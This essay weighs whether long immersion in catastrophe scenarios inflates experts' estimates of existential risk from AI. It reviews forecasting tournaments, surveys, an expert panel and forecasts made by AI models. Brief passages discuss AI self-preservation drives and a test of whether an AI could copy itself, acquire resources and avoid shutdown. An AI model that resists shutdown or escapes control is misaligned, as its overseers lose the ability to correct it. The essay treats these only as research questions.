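The tournament organisers' later journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Karger and Rosenberg think that careful weighing of evidence would not produce this pattern or the stubbornness on both sides. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the outcome. Forecasts about next year's AI models will soon be checked, but most forecasters will not live to see their forecasts for 2100 checked. This is close to a description of distortion, because it would explain how someone could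 make sensible forecasts about the near future and exaggerated ones about the end of the century.

But the theory behind the worry makes the same prediction. It concerns AI systems much more capable than people, which nobody in 2022 expected by the following summer. A researcher who thinks present systems are fairly harmless but a superintelligence would be deadly should agree with everyone else about the next few years and disagree about 2100. In 2026, Hubinger likewise rated the risk from existing models as "low" but put the risk within a decade above 10%.

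Because long-range forecasts get no feedback, a superforecaster who estimates a 0.001% risk for 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as a researcher who estimates 40%. Superforecasters also have a reputation for calm judgment to maintain. Karger and Rosenberg's explanation is therefore a reason to distrust long-range estimates in general. A further reason to distrust the high ones is that the most worried participants misjudged their peers.

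That mistake would make sense if worried people mix mostly with each other and come to think of their own figures as normal. They may also have expected the arguments to persuade other participants as they had persuaded them. The organisers gave every participant earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them around 5%. Anyone who relied on those would have guessed too high, but since everyone saw them, they don't easily explain why the most worried were further off. Someone who badly misjudges what superforecasters think could still be right about AI.

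### Who took part

The organisers recruited experts by approaching research groups, university departments and companies and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They then chose the best qualified from hundreds of applicants, so the experts were not a random sample of people who know about these dangers. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Because so many of the experts belong to this community, it is hard to separate the effect of membership from the effect of specialist knowledge.

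The dropout rate was also much higher among the experts (51%) than among the superforecasters (19%). A reader of the Institute's announcement suggested that this was because superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, while it is strange for a busy academic to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The reader proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting professors and doctoral students from unrelated fields as a better comparison group.

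If this is right, the experts' median was too high to represent experts in general. The theory is plausible, but dropouts could have biased the result in either direction, and we can't tell which without their final forecasts. Somebody who believes that AI may end the world within twenty years has more urgent things to do than refine a forecast for 2100, and one participant who stayed said it was partly because they had promised to.

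The superforecasters were also selected, in their case for success on questions that mostly resolved within two years. Forecasters do better on such questions if they expect things to stay as they are. This habit works well in most years, but it would lead them to underestimate a danger that has no precedent.

### Odds and percentages

The organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. That is close to the AI experts' 3% and well above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Taken at face value, this suggests that the superforecasters were the unusual group, and it counts against immersion as the explanation for the experts' figure, because the public had given the subject very little thought.

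Another result from the same research gives reason to doubt the public's figures. When the organisers asked for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell by a factor of roughly a million, to less than one in ten million.

People normally see percentages between about 5 and 95, in election forecasts or weather reports, so 1% feels like "hardly at all". They see odds in connection with lotteries. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in fifty million when asked for odds, and mean the same thing by both.

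The public's answer in odds is no more sensible than its answer in percentages. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes that humans don't create, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%, or about one in 23,000. The public's answer in odds was more than 400 times lower, even though it covered all causes, including nuclear war. Asking for percentages probably pushed people's answers up, and asking for odds alongside lottery-like examples probably pushed them down, so the survey mainly shows that most people have no settled number in mind.

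A change of format might move experts less than the public. An employee of the Institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, thought that most experts had arrived with considered views and that superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. A critic accepted both points but replied that the effect could still be large. If a change of format cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, both groups would have resisted it better than the public, but every headline figure from the tournament would still be an artifact of the format. Testing both versions on AI specialists would be cheap. If their answers moved by a factor of ten, that would be a clearer case of distortion than anything in the tournament, but it would point to immersion only if people who had spent longer on catastrophe scenarios moved further.

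### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and one topic. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

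The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. Participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

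The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Because the organisers had picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap can't be generalised to other specialists. How little the medians moved is more informative. The sceptics' arguments explain at most part of the concerned group's fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

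The final gap is about 5.3 in log-odds. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need to learn something about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, or seven or eight separate facts that are each twice as likely. The sceptics evidently didn't think the arguments they had read were anywhere near that strong as evidence.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against one of them, that people hadn't engaged properly or understood one another, since each group could summarise the other's case well. This makes the result harder to dismiss than the tournament's. If specialists know something that outsiders don't, they apparently can't pass it on in 80 hours of reading and discussion.

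Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The groups disagreed much more about the longer term, especially about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

This disagreement reflected more general differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

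Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last finding. One argued that anybody who predicts a break with the past needs several steps to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments more reliable, and that an argument which fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. A third went back to the two groups' summaries and found that the concerned group listed first among its reasons the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this claim out.

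The omission matters because, as in the dispute over Carlsmith's report, the claim would mean that the sceptics' view depends on a long series of steps. The sceptics could apparently describe their opponents' case quite well without absorbing it. But a reply that persuades nobody in eight weeks can't be very compelling to people who don't already half believe it. The collaboration fits selection, distortion and error by outsiders about equally well, and fits simple learning worst.

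The two groups may also have differed in temperament, although nobody gave the participants a personality test. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, which suggests that they may have been more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would be more open to new experiences. Such traits usually form long before people start working on AI risk, so if they do affect risk estimates, they support selection over immersion as the explanation.

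### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to do severe harm within the next thousand years, whether by causing extinction, halving the population or making people very unhappy. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, with medians of 88% and 90%.

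The sceptics thought the danger was real but distant. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics described their own risk estimates for this century as worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same policies.

People who had not spent their careers on catastrophe scenarios also gave AI a large chance of doing terrible harm eventually, which complicates the idea that immersion made the specialists see AI as a threat. If immersion distorted the concerned group's judgment, it seems to have changed how soon and how suddenly they expected the harm to come. Scenarios might well have that effect, since a story set in the 2030s is easier to picture than a slow decline over four centuries.

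The sceptics' figures are also hard to reconcile. A constant risk that added up to 30% over a thousand years would reach about 2.7% by 2100, over twenty times their median for an existential catastrophe by that date. The 30% and the median are for different events, and most of the 30% may be for misery or a smaller population. The sceptics may also have expected the risk to grow as AI became more powerful. But they already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, so they needed a reason to think that very little of the danger would come with it. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do so much damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

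### Questions that could settle the argument

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, and measured how far each answer would be expected to shift a person's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. They illustrate a fairly good question with a hypothetical concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. For the participant to be coherent, these two estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 25%, and they do.

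One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group said they would worry less if AI progressed for several more years without one.

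Even so, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the other strong questions mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help to create lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways. Each group would also learn a lot from finding out whether its own peers had changed their minds.

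As of December 2026, the METR question has about three years left, so the lack of a finding cannot yet count as the reassuring answer. AI agents can now complete long software tasks by themselves, which the models of spring 2023 could not, and this brings some of the necessary skills much closer. But an agent that can finish a long task may still be unable to survive an attempt to switch it off.

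The wording may also cause disagreement at the deadline. A reader of the study asked whether replication meant only that surviving copies could start new ones, or that the AI could break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The second is far harder for the largest models, which need specialised hardware. If an AI could copy itself onto rented machines but not into a guarded data centre, the concerned group might conclude that the danger had arrived, while the sceptics still waited for the demonstration they required.

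## Surveys and panels of AI experts

Surveys reach many experts who would never join a long tournament, including researchers who build AI and have hardly thought about catastrophe. But most surveys collect answers from each person only once, so they reveal little about how an opinion formed.

### Knowing the terms and fearing the risk

Severin Field wrote *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* partly to find out whether people who know the safety literature are more worried. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They said how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite the title, Field reports these ratings and no probabilities. AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and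 technical research than the best human scientists. These were the averages for six of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
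| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups nearly agree that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation, one of the more theoretical claims on the list. They disagree much more about whether people could switch such a system off and whether it is close enough to matter.

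The safety researchers in the first column made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded Field's work. There were probably only seven of them, since all nine of their published averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is eleven sevenths) and no other group size up to ten would produce those averages. Their 1.7-point gap with the academics on the first statement is still too large to put down to chance, but a group this small, drawn mostly from one programme, can't represent the field.

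Across the whole sample, people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better tended to think the risks were less overstated. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, which is hard to justify. Familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (the square of 0.23), and with 111 people the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.05 and −0.4.

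The safety researchers may account for most of that correlation. They scored about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else on the statement. Because they work on such ideas, it seems fair to guess that they were also 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else in familiarity with the term. Those two differences alone would create a correlation of about −0.16 in the full sample, even if familiarity made no difference among the academics and engineers. The correlation among academics only would be a better test.

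It is also unclear what familiarity with these terms measures. The most obscure of the four safety terms is "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. An engineer could study AI failures for ten years without encountering the phrase. Someone who knows it has probably spent time reading Yudkowsky and those around him, and may have picked up their worries along with their arguments.

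Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning, so by the same reasoning their concern might come from not knowing enough about it. Both explanations rest on correlations, which are not enough to establish what causes scepticism or concern.

Learning, selection and distortion would each produce this pattern. Field didn't ask respondents what they had believed before they encountered the idea, so the three explanations can't be distinguished from the survey results.

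### Five minutes with a frightening text

Field's reading test is better evidence about causes because respondents were randomly assigned a text. They rated the statements, spent up to five minutes reading one of four texts, and rated the statements again. The first text came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid and emotional account of the near future. In the second, Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the leading AI textbooks, summarised the fears about alignment. The third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, the neutral comparison, was a WIRED news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

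Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers of Aschenbrenner's scenario responded much like readers of the news article, although the experiments on imagination gave reason to expect the largest effect from the vivid text.

The test was small, however, with only 87 people continuing past the reading, or about 22 per text. If people's first and second ratings correlated at 0.8 (a guess), a comparison between two of the texts had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and a poor chance of detecting one half that size. When Hoes and Gilardi showed catastrophe headlines to thousands of members of the public, ratings on their five-point scale moved by 0.25 to 0.28 points. Field would have needed roughly 110 readers per text to detect an effect of that size.

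The result makes a sudden, large change of view unlikely, since five minutes of exposure to Aschenbrenner's work does not move the average academic close to the average safety researcher, 1.7 points away. But the study could easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point, and the worry about immersion is that small shifts accumulate over years.

Some readers objected to what they had read, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". On average, respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four. Experts may be on guard when they can tell that someone else's text is meant to alarm them. A researcher writing a threat model would have less of this protection, since people are seldom on guard against their own stories.

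### Surveys of people who work on the risk

Surveys of people who work full time on catastrophic risk from AI can supplement the evidence from Field's handful of safety researchers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people studying long-term AI risk at six organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind. Forty-four replied. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median was 20% for the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research.

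These estimates also cover outcomes less severe than extinction. When a reader asked how much lost value "drastically" implied, Bensinger thought that losing a tenth of humanity's potential would count. Others use "existential catastrophe" only for the loss of nearly all of that potential.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes a similar survey from nine months earlier. They approached 135 safety and governance researchers and heard from 75, a much better response rate than most surveys of AI experts get. The respondents' median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. The answers were lower than in Bensinger's survey, which is odd because this question also covered deliberate misuse of AI and should therefore have drawn higher ones.

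Clarke and Bensinger discussed several possible causes of the discrepancy. Clarke's respondents picked a probability from a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have led them to think low answers were normal. Bensinger's respondents wrote in their own number and knew that he was pessimistic. MIRI staff also made up 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey but about 2% in Clarke's, and their median answer in Bensinger's survey was 70%. Without them and the respondents who named no employer, Bensinger's median was still 26%, so the make-up of the sample explains only part of the difference.

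That split between employers counts against any simple effect of immersion. Everyone in Bensinger's survey was working on long-term AI risk or had worked on it a lot, yet the median at MIRI was almost three times the median elsewhere. Either MIRI attracted the most worried people, or working there made people more worried than working on the same subject at OpenAI did. Only five respondents were known to be from MIRI, but most people in the field would have guessed that there was such a gap.

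Bensinger had also recorded a prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10% chance that a failure to solve technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. In the survey, 11 out of 19 (58%) did. Like the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament, Bensinger had overestimated how worried other people were, in this case close colleagues. Bensinger thought the field might have changed since the original prediction in 2017. However, at least two readers who had forecast the survey's averages guessed too low.

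The figures have stayed high since. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Although they had all worked closely on the danger, their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so any bias from immersion has not been uniform enough to produce agreement.

### Who answers, and what they answer

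Most writers who want to know what AI researchers in general think turn to the survey that Katja Grace has led since 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its third round, which had 2,778 respondents. Half of them put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Most respondents design or study AI systems for a living and don't write disaster scenarios, so professional immersion in catastrophe can't be the main reason for their answers.

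Critics doubt that the respondents represent their colleagues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers received invitations, so roughly 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, objecting that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other unworried researchers also declined for this reason, the survey exaggerates the profession's concern.

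How much non-response inflates the median depends on how unevenly people replied. If researchers who give 5% or more were twice as likely to answer as those who give less, they would make up half of the respondents but only a third of the profession. For their true share to be as low as a tenth, they would have had to be nine times as likely to answer. That seems extreme for a long questionnaire mostly about other things, such as when machines will be able to do various jobs. Non-response could easily make the median too high by a factor of two or three, but it probably can't make a fringe opinion look widespread.

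Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand how it works. But Dietterich also objects that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that it is a serious possibility, and a better response rate would not address that objection.

One way round this is to let researchers name their own worries. For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team asked over 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and found that most were not preoccupied with extinction. This is compatible with Grace's result, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of misinformation is already under way may well name misinformation. An open question shows what is on people's minds but doesn't measure how probable they think a risk is. It would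 still be useful for studying immersion, because the availability heuristic should inflate estimates of risks that come to mind without prompting.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that unease has spread well beyond safety specialists. But the result is a policy preference and can't be converted into a p(doom), because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could reasonably want to slow down, and so could one who is mainly worried about jobs.

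### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel that avoids some of these problems. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

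The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts' forecasts of AI progress differed little by field in the panel's first three waves. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, but where they differed, experts tended to expect faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected its account of one question after a dispute about whether respondents had given their own forecasts or predicted how others would answer. titotal, who had written about the weaknesses of existential risk estimates, published an explanation of the error.

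The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. As in the tournament, this meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, as well as without any scenario. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

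| Assumption about progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the panel's estimates without a scenario fall about halfway, in log-odds, between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts, who had put the risk by 2100 at 12%. The panel's forecasts for 2030 are almost the same as the AI experts' in 2022, but they cover only four and a half years instead of more than eight, so the panel's estimate of the risk per year was about 50% higher. The panel therefore saw somewhat more danger in the next few years than the AI experts had in 2022, and much less in the rest of the century.

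Recruitment is a more likely explanation for the second difference than experts changing their minds. Over 40% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, and they had volunteered for months of debate about human extinction. A panel that asks economists and policy specialists about many effects of AI, from energy to medicine, should attract people with more ordinary views of the risk. AI also advanced enormously between the two surveys, and it would be strange if specialists had responded by halving their estimates for 2100.

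That explanation fits selection better than learning, but it doesn't exclude distortion. The panel's members have probably spent less time on catastrophe scenarios than the tournament's experts had, so the immersion hypothesis also predicts a lower estimate from the panel. The Institute could easily investigate this by asking panel members how many hours they have spent on such work and when they started, then tracking whose estimates change over the three years.

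The two groups may also have differed in how fast they expected AI to progress. Under the rapid scenario, the panel's median for 2100 is 10%, close to the 12% from the 2022 tournament. If the tournament attracted AI experts who assumed fast progress, it may have selected for that expectation as much as for fear of AI.

In the ninth wave, the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts did to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, against 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. The Institute's summary of the wave gives no separate superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, so it's unclear from the summary whether the gap of 2022 has closed. The 70% median does show that generalists can take harm from AI very seriously when the harm resembles industrial accidents and cyberattacks that have already happened.

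Definitions can create much larger gaps than recruitment does. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panel members usually see the group's answers and then revise their own. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 risk categories more than 10% likely to become catastrophic. The gap between these estimates and LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 need not reflect panic, because the MIT panel's catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

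LEAP's smaller event is a fairer comparison, since it also has a threshold of $100 billion. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% chance of the event by 2050 gives about 15% by 2031, which is much closer to the MIT figures for single categories.

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The categories overlap, and several kinds of AI failure could share a cause, so the true total would be lower. Even so, support theory predicts that judging a list of 24 risks one at a time will push estimates up, even among experts who have never written a threat model.

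### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models as well. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the institute's page for the dashboard that Harford discussed, explains that every week each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

The launch forecasts came from two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median probabilities for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity as 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's figure for 2050 was a little lower, at below 5%, perhaps because the forecasts change from week to week.

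The models' risk estimates were three times as high as those of LEAP's experts for 2050, and more than twice as high for 2100. This would be surprising if high estimates came only from human motives or anxiety, because an AI model has no career, friends or grants in AI safety and didn't choose the subject.

However, the models' forecasts are not independent of human ones. The models learned from human writing, including threat models, science fiction and arguments about p(doom), and they can look up earlier forecasts before giving their own. Their medians for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The models may have reached similar estimates by weighing the evidence, or they may have stayed near the tournament's results after finding them or absorbing them in training.

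The median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5% among the models and 4.2% among LEAP's experts. Subtracting each group's figure for AI leaves about 2.5% and 2.2% for everything else. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the models' forecasts don't seem to be more pessimistic in general, and nearly all of the difference concerns AI. Perhaps the models' forecasts better reflect how fast AI is improving. Or perhaps the people who write about AI catastrophe at length mostly expect it, so the text available to a model is selected in much the same way as the field's membership.

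The models' estimates also differed. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Both were presumably trained on much of the same material, so the difference must come from something else, such as how each company trained its model to reason or talk about risk. AI companies have commercial and political interests in how dangerous their products sound, and a model's estimates could reflect those interests even if the model has none of its own.

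The Institute bases its case for trusting the forecasts on accuracy. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting skill. That is impressive, but a high score, whether from a model or a human, is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

AI models make possible an experiment that couldn't be run on people. A researcher could start a thousand identical copies of a model, have half of them write catastrophe scenarios for the equivalent of months, give the other half the same facts and a neutral task, and then ask all of them for a forecast. No copy could choose or leave its group. If the scenario writers gave higher estimates and did worse on questions with known answers, writing the scenarios would have distorted their judgment. The result would apply directly only to models, whose memories and moods work differently from a person's, but the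 experiment would come closer to the ideal study than any survey has.

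## Who has predicted AI more accurately so far

If spending years thinking about catastrophe damages judgment in general, people who do it should also make worse forecasts on ordinary questions whose answers are now known. Nobody seems to have scored AI safety researchers as a separate group, but the 2022 tournament, the later panels and a few public bets allow some comparison between people who worry about AI and people who mostly don't.

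### The first tournament questions to resolve

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and the 57th percentile, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

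On AI, the experts did better. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
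| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. One surprise of this kind is only two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four questions were unrelated, the results together would be about 65 times as likely. The experts also underestimated the pace of progress, giving each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance.

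The Olympiad result was also close. The research group Epoch AI points out in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that OpenAI's and Google's models solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve. If one more of the six had been hard, the models might have missed gold. AI's first gold would then probably have come a year or so later, and such a short delay would have done little to vindicate a forecast of 2.3%.

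### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median prediction had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

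Perhaps the experts just expect every technology to advance quickly, and AI is the one that did. The tournament's definition of a domain expert implies that the experts on these questions were climate specialists, and so different people from the AI experts. If so, the habit the two groups share would be enthusiasm about their own fields.

These experts were too hopeful about climate remedies, although immersion in climate disasters might have been expected to make them despair. The same habit of overrating a technology could make a climate disaster look less likely, because hydrogen is a remedy, and an AI disaster look more likely, because AI is the source of the danger.

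Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat on many of the questions, which were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, however, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the difference between the groups, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

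The Institute also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy, compared their estimates of the dangers by 2100, and found no link between accuracy and those estimates. If immersion had seriously damaged people's judgment, the highest estimates should have come disproportionately from the least accurate quarter. But the test isn't very sensitive. Someone who expects all technology to move fast would gain points on AI and lose them on hydrogen, so a combined score could hide both errors. Thirty-eight questions also give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, which would make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

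### The record up to late 2026

Most forecasts made since then have also been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Anyone who read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted well.

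This isn't a neutral scoring, because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the list includes Todd's own failures, such as a forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says the error came partly from not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on such a test is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

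Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 its median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, found by its models. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because forecasts made with methods that work well in other fields keep underestimating it.

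Most of the researchers who predicted 2054 build AI systems and don't write disaster scenarios, so immersion in catastrophe can't explain why their forecast was too late. Their daily work on AI didn't prevent the error.

The panel's members have since raised their forecasts, on average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will matter by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger increase closed more than half of the gap between the groups.

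On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Both groups think AGI is 80% likely to arrive before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters barely changed their estimates of extinction risk after months of argument in 2022, but they do seem to change their forecasts of AI progress when they see results.

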